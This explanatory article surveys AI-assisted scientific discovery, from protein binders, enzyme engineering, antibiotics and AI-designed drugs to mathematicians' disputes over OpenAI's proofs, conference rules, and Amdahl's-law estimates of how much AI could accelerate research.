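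Co-Scientist also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The targets were among the chemical switches that control which genes a cell uses. Treatments aimed at them reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and helped liver cells regenerate. Organoids are more like a patient's liver than a layer of cells is, but they have little or no immune system or blood supply.

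The last test used a question that researchers had already answered in unpublished experiments. Certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria with the help of viruses. Each piece builds its own shell but needs a virus's tail to get into a new cell. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London had found out how the same piece could turn up in many different species. They asked Co-Scientist to explain this, and it proposed that the pieces use tails from many different viruses, as the experiments had shown.

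This is good evidence that the system can come up with a correct hypothesis, because the answer hadn't been published. But the result added no new knowledge, since people already had the answer. They also knew the question was a good one, and a well-chosen question makes the answer much easier to find.

Experts took part in all three tests. Gottweis and colleagues say they designed the system to work with experts, so it is closer to a well-read collaborator than to a machine that works from the question alone.

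### Molecules that pass a first test

A binder is a protein that sticks firmly to another protein, and many modern drugs work this way. Designing one from scratch used to take months per target protein. Specialised AI models made this much faster, but experts still spent days or weeks running them, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. In summer 2026, Anthropic tried giving that job to Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview for 15 targets. Outside laboratories, including Adaptyv Bio, made and tested the designs.

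The models found at least one working binder for 14 of the 15 target proteins, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs, or 27%, were confirmed as binders, and that 10 to 15% is typical. Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of targets, because some proteins are much easier to bind than others.

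One of the 15 targets got no working design. The 1,320 designs averaged 88 per target, and if each had an independent 27% chance of working, the chance of 88 failures in a row would be about one in a trillion. So the failures must have had a common cause, as with the repeated attempts at AES, and 88 more designs of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

The outside tests make this better evidence than a company's word, although nobody had peer-reviewed the results when The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* covered them. Outsiders may find the campaign hard to repeat. Anthropic blocks protein design on Claude Fable 5, its most capable model at the time, because the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon. A binder is also only a starting point for a drug, which must reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough and do no serious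 harm.

Anthropic also tested Claude on routine analytical chemistry, where it was useful but didn't discover anything. Claude turned one sample's measurements into a report within 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour of work per sample, so most of the four days was presumably waiting.

César de la Fuente's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania looks for new antibiotics because bacteria keep evolving resistance to the old ones. Newsroom America reports that his team uses ChatGPT and Codex to help build algorithms that pick out promising molecules, then makes and tests those molecules itself.

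In August 2025, his laboratory reported in *Nature Microbiology* that it had searched the proteins of 233 species of archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. A deep-learning model that the laboratory had built scored fragments of these proteins and found 12,623 that might kill bacteria. The researchers made 80 of them, and 93% worked against at least one species of harmful bacteria in laboratory tests. One reduced infections in mice about as well as polymyxin B, an antibiotic that doctors keep for infections that resist other drugs.

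The 93% applies only to the 80 molecules the researchers picked, less than 1% of the candidates, so the rest may do worse. Still, a test in a living animal is harder to pass than one in a dish.

### Laboratories where robots run the experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment, robots carry it out, and the result feeds into the next choice. The idea is older than chatbots. Early examples include Eve, a robot that screened possible drugs, and a system that learned how to grow carbon nanotubes at a chosen speed. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 systems, 26 of which physically handle experiments.

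One of the clearest recent examples is a system built at the University of Illinois and described in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025). It changes an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, so that it does a particular job better. People supply the enzyme's sequence and a way to measure how well it works. A language model trained on protein sequences suggests changes, robots build and test the new versions, and a second model learns from the measurements which changes to combine next.

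A protein 230 amino acids long has 4,370 versions that differ from it in one place and about 9.5 million that differ in two. The platform built fewer than 500 versions of each of its two enzymes, in four rounds over four weeks. One enzyme was a phytase, which farmers add to animal feed so that animals can absorb more phosphorus. Its best new version was 26 times as active as the original in neutral conditions. The best versions of the other enzyme were 16 times as active in one reaction and had a 90-fold stronger preference for the desired starting material.

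The process included laboratory measurements, so the result had already been tested experimentally when the robots finished. The platform also ran the whole cycle from idea to experiment and back, which is the most ambitious meaning of AI "discovering science". But it did so for a narrow kind of question. It could improve an enzyme without explaining why the changes helped, and it couldn't have identified another enzyme as worth studying.

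Xu and colleagues explain why a smoothly running robot doesn't guarantee good science. They distinguish the conditions the software set, the actual conditions and the instrument readings. Suppose the software sets a furnace to 900 degrees, but a worn part keeps it from getting above 850. The sample comes out badly, and the software then treats 900 degrees as too hot. The poor result alone doesn't show whether the problem was the chosen temperature or the furnace.

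The opposite can happen too, where the robots do everything correctly and the software misreads what they made.

### New materials that weren't new

The best-known failure of this kind dates from November 2023, when a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had tried to make 58 new inorganic materials and succeeded with 41 in 17 days. Computers had predicted that the materials would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and AI software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays.

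Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The main problem was disorder. The predictions assumed that each kind of atom has its own fixed place in the crystal, but in a real sample two similar metals often swap places at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that were already known. The ordered and disordered forms scatter X-rays in very similar ways, and the software had misidentified the disordered forms as ordered ones.

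The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what a robotic laboratory can do by itself, and the robots did make real materials. The weak part was the software that checked the results, which compared each product with the predicted material and reported a match when the two were only similar. An experienced chemist would probably have suspected disorder, because it is so common in this kind of compound.

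### What happened in patients

Two drugs have gone much further than anything from Co-Scientist or Claude, with opposite results. Both came from specialised AI systems rather than frontier models.

Recursion, a drug company in Utah, used software to compare images of diseased cells before and after treatment with many different compounds. This led to REC-994, a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. In a mid-stage trial the drug seemed safe, and early brain scans suggested it might be shrinking the clusters. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025, though the software's results for the cells may well have been correct.

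The more hopeful case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by 98 millilitres on average for those on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres for those on a placebo.

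That result is encouraging, but the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients. In groups that small, a few unusual patients can change the average a lot. Larger and longer trials are needed to show whether the benefit is real.

When Altman expressed hope in October for a treatment candidate, a specialised AI system had arguably already produced one, rentosertib, which had reached patients. He presumably meant that a general-purpose model would produce one, which would be new.

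### How the cases compare with the mathematics

The table shows how far each result has got.

| Case | What people did | Best evidence | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART repeats in viral DNA | Wrote the brief, ran the laboratory tests | Repeats in the DNA, short RNAs in the virus | Pattern confirmed, purpose unknown |
| Mouse-brain leads | Made the atlas, rated the reports | Experts preferred the swarm's reports | Hypotheses |
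| Co-Scientist on leukaemia | Set the goal, chose candidates, tested them | Drugs killed cancer cells in a dish | Confirmed in the laboratory |
| Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis | Set the goal, tested the targets | Less scarring in organoids | Confirmed in the laboratory |
| Co-Scientist on bacterial DNA | Found the answer first | Match with unpublished experiments | Confirmed, but people already knew it |
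| Claude's protein binders | Tested the designs | Binders for 14 of 15 targets | Confirmed by outside laboratories |
| Antibiotics from archaea | Built the model, made and tested 80 molecules | One worked in mice | Confirmed in the laboratory |
| Robot-engineered enzymes | Chose the enzymes and the measure of success | 26-fold gain in activity for one enzyme | Confirmed in the laboratory |
| A-Lab materials | Chose the targets, built the laboratory | Reanalysis found nothing new | Overturned |
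| REC-994 | Ran the trial | Early signs of benefit faded | Reached patients, then dropped |
| Rentosertib | Ran the trial | Better breathing in a small group | Reached patients, needs a larger trial |

These results are much weaker than the mathematical ones. Nothing in the table answers a question as important as the Navier–Stokes problem, and nobody has checked any of these results as thoroughly as Lean and outside mathematicians checked that proof. Even the confirmed results are mostly first steps, such as a molecule that sticks to its target or a drug that works on cells.

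Part of the reason is that an experiment supports a smaller claim than a proof does. A proof can cover every fluid of a certain kind, while an experiment testing a drug on leukaemia cells shows only how those cells respond to the doses used over a few days. Showing that the drug treats leukaemia takes a series of further experiments, including clinical trials, and the drug can fail at any stage.

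A deeper reason is that the answer to a mathematical problem follows from the problem itself, so a model that thinks long enough can in principle find it. Nobody can work out what ART does by reasoning alone. The information may not exist in any paper or database, in which case 10,000 agents could read everything written about viruses and still only guess. More test-time compute gives better guesses, but somebody still has to test them by growing the virus, disabling the enzyme and seeing what changes.

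Slow experiments also hold back training, because they give a model far fewer scores to learn from than Lean does. The Illinois robots, which are fast for biology, produced fewer than 500 measurements per enzyme in four weeks. That was enough to improve an enzyme, because each measurement was a number that could be used to rank the versions. Possible answers to a question like what causes Alzheimer's disease can't be ranked by such a number, and one informative experiment can take years.

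## Do scientists accept these as discoveries made by a machine?

Scientists have argued less about whether AI's mathematical results are correct than about who deserves the credit, whether a proof that nobody understands counts as knowledge, and how a company should behave when its model solves hundreds of other people's problems. Many of these arguments concern what to do with the results, but some are relevant to how close a machine for scientific discovery is.

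### Who made the discovery?

AI companies tend to describe their systems as the discoverers. When Anthropic announced the ART repeats in September, it also revealed it had set up a molecular biology laboratory earlier in the year. Claude agents there read the literature and form hypotheses, which human scientists test. Anthropic said this laboratory had made its first discovery.

James O'Donnell objected in MIT Technology Review that companies treat AI as something that makes discoveries itself, rather than as a tool like a microscope. Some people think this describes science poorly, since new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools. O'Donnell accepts that narrowing down a huge library of DNA sequences is useful, but wants clearer standards for calling the result a discovery.

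In June, Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told The Washington Post that people wrongly imagine "a box of conjectures" from which mathematicians pull one out and try to prove it. Williams is on the team behind First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems. Other experts told the newspaper that mathematics also depends on human taste and judgement, including in choosing problems.

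Several human contributions to the Navier–Stokes proof support the critics. The Clay Institute chose the problem, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of stacking layers of flow, and OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed on useful findings. But the machine came up with the idea of adding ripples to a vortex to keep the outside force smooth, which a microscope can't do. If a graduate student had done that, mathematicians would have said that she solved the problem and owed a great deal to Córdoba. All mathematicians depend on earlier work, so the machine's dependence on it is a reason to share the credit, not to deny that the machine found anything.

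Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*, reports a more serious accusation about the same proof. A mathematician accused OpenAI of piggybacking on his unreleased research, and of threatening to ruin his career when he said he would go public. OpenAI's account mentions only a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, which is a reason to try them but not a method for solving them. If the agents did benefit from unpublished ideas, the proof would be just as correct, but it would be weaker evidence that a machine for scientific discovery is close, because people would have supplied more than the question.

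The ART case is almost the reverse. Nobody had asked the agent to look for repeats, so the complaint that people choose the problems and the comparison with a microscope are both weak here. But other scientists had collected the DNA sequences, Anthropic's staff did the laboratory work, and nobody knows what the system is for. If the Copenhagen researcher is right that the finding matches his team's earlier work, the pattern wasn't new either. It is hard to call ART a discovery by a machine because so little has come of it yet.

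A machine for scientific discovery, as defined here, may work on questions supplied by people, so Williams's point about choosing problems is an objection to claims that AI can take over a scientist's whole job, not to such a machine.

Formal authorship is simpler. OpenAI said in October that it does not "seek academic credit for the discoveries produced by our internal models", Pearl reported. The call for papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows only human authors and holds them responsible for what they submit. Authors vouch for a paper and answer for its mistakes, which a model can't do even if it came up with every idea in the paper.

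### Is a proof knowledge if nobody understands it?

Mathematicians who publish a proof are traditionally expected to understand it, to have checked it and to be able to explain it to colleagues. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), sets out these norms and notes that a person can now get a proof from an AI system without meeting any of them. AGMAI's nine members are mathematicians who advise AI companies on such questions.

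In August, the quantum information theorist Henry Yuen read an OpenAI proof in his field. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he asked what else the proof's techniques could prove and what it revealed about quantum information, and answered, "I have no idea." He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and found the jargon in its replies frustrating. The way the proof was written also disappointed him.

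The problem grew much larger on 6 October, when OpenAI released its papers on 372 open problems. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her.

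Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply when other results seemed to rule that out. She asked GPT-6 Astra to state clearly what one key component does, and it put together a statement from claims scattered across the paper. The proof also introduces a new code, which she called "some alien craziness". She still thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens", and that a more natural proof might exist.

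The result is useful even before anyone understands the proof. Suppose you want to divide the people at a party between two rooms to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A fast method is guaranteed to separate at least about 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible division. Theorists had shown that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. The conjecture now has a Lean proof, so they no longer need to assume it for this theorem and many others like it.

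But they don't yet have the ideas behind the proof. Aaronson expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do many new things, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research, unless people are happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too.

That exception matters because if next year's models can build on the Unique Games proof, mathematics could keep advancing while people understand less and less of it. AGMAI would count that as a loss, because it regards human understanding of mathematics as "one of the crowning glories of millennia of human development". This is a disagreement about what mathematics is for, since a machine that produces correct proofs nobody can follow is still producing new results.

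Understanding matters more when there is no computer-checked proof, because a person has to follow the argument to find out whether it is right. Leech and colleagues counted about 216 of the 372 results without a complete Lean proof. OpenAI also claimed full solutions to only 63% of the problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The unchecked papers are weaker evidence about how close the machine is until experts have read them.

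### Raw research data and the shepherds

OpenAI tried a different approach on 26 October, when it announced its results on local smoothing, the exponential time hypothesis and quantum chromodynamics. It called the manuscripts "raw research data" and relied on its "shepherds" to organise groups that would make sense of them.

The phrase is a little misleading, because a proof that Lean has verified already establishes its conclusion, while raw data from a telescope supports no conclusion until somebody interprets it. But the phrase is also an admission that OpenAI has left much of the work to other people.

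It also lets OpenAI decide who sees a result first. The company acknowledged that its choice of shepherds "creates asymmetry of information". Pearl wrote that the plan, taken to extremes, could resemble the way the warlord in *Mad Max: Fury Road* doles out water to his thirsty subjects.

In *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, the shepherds for the exponential time hypothesis, wrote to other theorists that OpenAI had told them about a "claimed refutation" and that their names might appear in connection with its release. They wanted to explain their perspective and invited others to take part.

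Understanding of this result has spread quickly. Two days after the announcement, Computational Complexity already recommended Ryan O'Donnell's simpler proof as the place to start. By then, Bernardo Subercaseaux had also noticed a new consequence, a slightly faster way to simulate machines that are allowed to guess. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the experts' judgement as pending. Three weeks later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an 18-page proof that needs no outside results.

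AI had created the need for a readable proof, and it also helped Mazor and Pass write one. They say that the main ideas in their constructions are their own, but that they used Astra extensively to study the problem and explore possible approaches.

How much credit the shepherds deserve for this progress is unclear. None of the three shepherds wrote any of the simpler proofs, and theorists would have raced to understand such a famous result anyway. The physics group decided to write up its result before releasing anything, so outsiders can't follow its progress. No account of the local smoothing group's progress has turned up.

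The exponential time hypothesis is also an unusually favourable case, because hundreds of papers depended on it. If one specialist needed a month to understand each of the 372 papers from 6 October, understanding them all would take 31 years of work, so many may go unread for a long time.

### The "giant bomb" and Altman's reply

TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports that academics have called OpenAI's flood of papers a "giant bomb". Some called the breakthroughs "fantastic", while others found the pace "psychologically taxing". One commented, "It's really cool and terrible at the same time".

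On 21 September, before the papers came out, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model, in training only since 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI didn't give details, and said its staff were discussing how best to inform the field. This caused trouble for mathematicians, who knew that some of the problems they were working on might already have solutions, but not which ones. Gonzalez (2026), in *OpenAI’s mathematical breakthroughs roil the field*, reports that experts think AI could revolutionize mathematics, but only if it provides the proofs.

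OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they set up AGMAI as an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement. Its members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, another member, Hairer (2026), rejected suggestions that the group belonged to OpenAI. He said its members take no money from the company and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the duty to keep confidential information private.

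AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September. The first was that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI released the 372 papers a week later and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice. It did not agree to stop the testing, but it put the papers in a public repository with procedures for revising and citing them, and promised better citations and clearer writing in future.

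A second group, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thought this position was untenable. He argued that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve an open problem, and that the group had given no reason why holding back would serve the public and not just some mathematicians' careers. He also thought a ban would be unenforceable once anyone with a subscription could use models this good. He does want researchers to press AI companies to behave better, especially on safety and the overall pace of AI progress.

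Landymore describes a more practical worry, that a wealthy company could hear someone is making progress on a problem, spend millions of dollars on computing and solve it first. A doctoral student might lose three years of work in a weekend. People might then stop talking openly about unfinished research, which would hurt mathematics even if every AI proof were correct.

Altman responded on the Cheeky Pint podcast on 29 October. He accepted that OpenAI was disrupting mathematics, but said the work had to go on. He said that, on balance, the world deserves to understand how the universe works, and that OpenAI should not be "sitting on a major fundamental science discovery".

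This doesn't answer AGMAI, though it is a good reply to anyone who wants OpenAI to keep its results secret. The group objected to OpenAI working on these problems with models nobody else can use, and wanted the company to release results responsibly. OpenAI could take another month to make the papers readable and still publish everything. It had already waited at least 15 days between announcing its first 100 solutions and releasing them. Altman says the world deserves to understand the universe, but a proof that even Moshkovitz can't read without help only begins to provide that understanding.

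These complaints don't suggest that the machine is further away. Mathematicians are upset because the model solved their problems. OpenAI's secrecy, though, makes the company's progress harder to measure. Leech and colleagues note that the October model produced results on about 9% of the problems OpenAI gave it, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed greatly in difficulty. Outsiders would need the full lists, the prompts and the failed attempts to interpret either number.

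### New rules for conferences and hiring

Theoretical computer scientists have changed their rules quickly. In a document explaining its new policies, STOC's 99-member programme committee, which has no AI product to sell, says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. AI that makes this possible is close to the definition of a machine for scientific discovery.

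The committee also expects AI to bring many more mediocre papers. Submissions had already risen by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. For 2027, STOC adopted five rules that it describes as experiments.

| Rule | The committee's main reason |
|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Keeps the number of papers manageable |
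| No anonymous authors | Authors should stand behind their work |
| All submissions are public | Discourages rushed drafts, and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality |
| An author must explain the paper on video | Shows that the authors understand it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI, and should disclose it | AI can help with research, writing and checking |

The videos should last 20 to 30 minutes. Authors can use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves, according to STOC's instructions. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

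The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The limit of five per author can do little to limit growth from new authors. If each listed paper had a 25-minute video, watching them all once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member, which is manageable, though reviewers don't have to watch them. The doubling is weak evidence of how many real discoveries there were, since nobody has yet sorted the good papers from the bad.

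FOCS, another leading theory conference, is considering changes too. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority. These goals include selecting the best papers, spreading understanding and introducing young researchers to the field. The survey followed a lively discussion at the conference's business meeting on 9 November and runs until 4 January 2027.

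Hiring may be harder to fix. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, notes that theorists list authors alphabetically, so it was already hard to tell who contributed what. Authors now often disclose how they used AI, but he expects them to word these disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once careers depend on them. Some recommendation letters also seem to be AI-generated. He asks whether departments will reward good prompting and access to expensive models.

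Fortnow, a little drily, endorses a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, for example through a blackboard talk. A live discussion is harder to fake than a video, because the committee can ask questions the candidate hasn't rehearsed.

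Mathematicians are moving in a similar direction. In late October, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting. It also calls for formal proofs to supplement existing practice and for more places to publish explanations and databases. It acknowledges that many of these changes may mean more work for faculty, at least for a while.

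Fortnow is more worried about how long the change took than about the extra work. Departments were counting papers long before AI could write them, and he recalls a saying that deans can't read but they can count. He asks why theorists needed AI to make them value quality over quantity.

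## How much could such a machine speed up science?

A machine for scientific discovery could make mathematics many times faster, but would speed up medicine much less unless clinical trials also became quicker. Surveys suggest that scientists who use today's AI get 1.2 to 1.9 times as much done. In the best controlled trial, social scientists with an AI agent started more projects but didn't produce more papers. These gains are far smaller than the figure from Altman's podcast interview of 6 December, that one year of research could match 100 to 1,000 years of progress.

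### A century of progress in a year

EconoTimes presented that figure as Altman's own range for what AI might do in future, but he seems to have been less definite. In 凤凰网's translation, a host raises the idea of fitting a thousand years of invention into one year, and Altman answers that it is hard to tell whether the scale is a thousand years, a hundred or something else. The translation is edited, so he may have been firmer elsewhere in the 46-minute conversation. But here he declined to choose a number, so 100 to 1,000 is better read as a range he didn't rule out than as a forecast.

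Altman thinks the speedup could be large because swarms of AI agents offer a new way to get more out of AI, in addition to building bigger models. According to 凤凰网's other translation, he said the agents don't care who gets the credit and drop an approach as soon as they find a better one. He named computing power as the bottleneck. He also said that institutions may not absorb advances as quickly as machines produce them, because machines run on "machine time" and people on "human time".

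The answer depends largely on what counts as a year of progress. Patel estimates that the Navier–Stokes agents did about 4,000 years' worth of human thinking, but nobody would say that mathematics advanced by 4,000 years that week.

### The arithmetic of speeding up one part

A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, helps to test the figure. Suppose AI can accelerate a share *p* of the time a project takes, and makes that part *s* times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) for the unchanged part plus *p*/*s* for the accelerated part. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

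*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four spent finding a candidate and eight on trials and approval. If a machine cuts the four years to two weeks, *p* is one third and *s* is 104. The whole process then takes eight years and two weeks, which is only about 1.5 times faster. Finding the candidate instantly would save only two more weeks. Altman used a similar example in the interview, saying that a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval.

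The whole 12 years would have to shrink to about six weeks for drugs to arrive 100 times faster, and to about four days for them to arrive 1,000 times faster. The table shows the overall speed-up for different values of *p* and *s*.

| Share of the time that AI accelerates | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (the drug example) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
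| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table, because nearly all the work is thinking and a computer can do much of the checking. If AI made 99% of that work 100 times faster, mathematics would go about 50 times faster. The remaining 1%, which might include choosing problems and reading the results, would then take about half the time.

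The formula describes how long one project takes, so it can understate progress in a whole field. If a machine found 100 good drug candidates at once and hospitals could test them all, patients would still wait eight years, but then 100 drugs would arrive together. In practice there aren't enough hospitals, patients or money to test them all at once, so most would wait their turn. Finding better candidates would help more than finding more of them. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds, and if AI raised that to one in two, the same trials would produce five times as many drugs.

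Anthropic published a more detailed calculation in November, in *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). Its researchers analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and surveyed 528 scientists, then modelled what would happen if AI did all the non-physical work and research budgets stayed the same. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), scientific output would rise by 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science. Researchers in those three fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work.

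If 40% of the time is unchanged, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 2.5. Anthropic's figure is probably higher because its model also includes costs, so a laboratory can use the money it saves on thinking to run more experiments. With AI's current abilities, the model gives gains of a factor of about 2 in computing and 1.4 in chemistry, assuming that scientists adopt AI widely.

Even if AI did all the thinking, this model's estimate would not get near 100. But the model doesn't fully count equipment and materials, or the quality of the hypotheses, so its estimate may be too high for laboratories with expensive instruments, and too low if AI's ideas turn out to be much better than people's.

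### Computing power and energy

Running a swarm like the one in the Navier–Stokes effort for a full year would cost several hundred million dollars at the same rate, and running a thousand would cost several hundred billion. Easier problems, like the ten that OpenAI's model solved in August, cost far less. Computing power therefore mainly limits how many of the hardest problems companies can work on at once.

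This limit seems to be easing. Altman said in December that planned construction could relieve the pressure on data centres. Better models also help, because they need fewer attempts at each problem. But in August he described the construction as fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). It requires chip factories, financing and electricity, which may be especially slow to expand because new power stations and grid connections often take years.

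OpenAI had also dropped its video generator, Sora, and its web browser, Atlas, to save scarce computing power and staff for priorities that included scientific discovery.

### Experiments

When a host asked what 2027 would bring in biology and medicine, Altman said he expected big progress. But he had no strong intuition about how much research slows down when it needs data from the physical world, and experts in those fields had given him very different predictions.

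For now, AI may be making this bottleneck worse, because it produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. If a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and AI increases its list from 60 to 600, it still tests only 50, so it gains only if AI helps it choose a better 50.

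Robots like those in Illinois can speed up quick tests, but many experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. Even if a robot feeds and weighs mice day and night, a study of ageing still takes as long as the mice take to age.

### Trials and regulation

A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease has to last until the untreated patients get noticeably worse. AI can't shorten that wait unless researchers find an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts how patients will do. Other delays come from recruiting patients, signing contracts with hospitals and waiting for regulators. Anthropic, which is trying to speed up drug development, wrote that many parts of that work depend more on policy and operations than on better science.

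Covid-19 showed how much time people can save when they have to. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine received emergency authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The companies overlapped stages they would normally run in sequence, and governments ordered doses in advance. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trial soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo, and few other diseases offer such conditions.

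In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration started a programme that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. In the drug example, saving ten months this way would raise the overall speed-up from about 1.5 times to 1.7 times. Halving the eight years of trials and approval would raise it to about three times, far more than any further improvement in finding candidates could.

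### Human attention

People still have to decide which results matter, check the ones that a computer can't, and learn enough to use them. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026), a physicist, describes how this slowed him down. He had worked with Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude by itself found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many were correct but unremarkable, so Schwartz needed experts in those fields to spend time helping him steer the toolkit towards questions they cared about.

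The amount of material to read is also a problem. In the December podcast, the hosts said that a machine can write a 250,000-page proof, which no person could. At 50 pages a day, five days a week, a mathematician would need about 19 years to read it. Altman said he had watched a model produce more than ten million lines of Lean in a few hours.

AI can help by explaining its results, as it did for Moshkovitz, and Altman expects machines to get better at this. But in an OpenAI survey of scientists who use ChatGPT, the most common difficulty, named by 45.4%, was the time they spend checking and correcting its output, 凤凰网 reports. People may also deliberately limit the pace. Altman now wants a cap on how much smarter than people models can become, partly so that people can still understand what is happening.

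### What working scientists have gained so far

That survey was part of OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*. OpenAI also analysed messages from more than 1,800 scientists, the number the study is best known for. Only 251 people answered the survey, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). They estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The estimate was highest for writing software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for administration, at 1.35 times.

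OpenAI also asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About 72% thought AI would save at least three of those years, and 21.6% thought it would save at least seven. Saving seven years would make the discovery about 3.3 times faster. Among mathematicians and statisticians, 31% thought AI would save at least seven years, compared with 10% of engineers, which is what Amdahl's law would predict.

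All of these people had applied for more access to ChatGPT and then agreed to answer questions about AI, so they were probably keener on it than most scientists. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许 [Xu], 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts their estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts are worse. A 2025 trial by METR provides some evidence for his view. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much stronger, but people may be no better at judging how much time AI saves them.

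The scientists in Google's survey reported a smaller gain, saving nearly seven hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours and saves seven does what used to take 47, about 1.2 times as much. OpenAI's respondents may have been thinking mainly of the tasks they use ChatGPT for.

Both surveys measure the use of AI as an assistant. In OpenAI's data, users asked ChatGPT to carry out research from start to finish in only 0.4% of scientific messages. In Anthropic's data, generating ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, although the scientists it surveyed considered this the most important activity for new discoveries.

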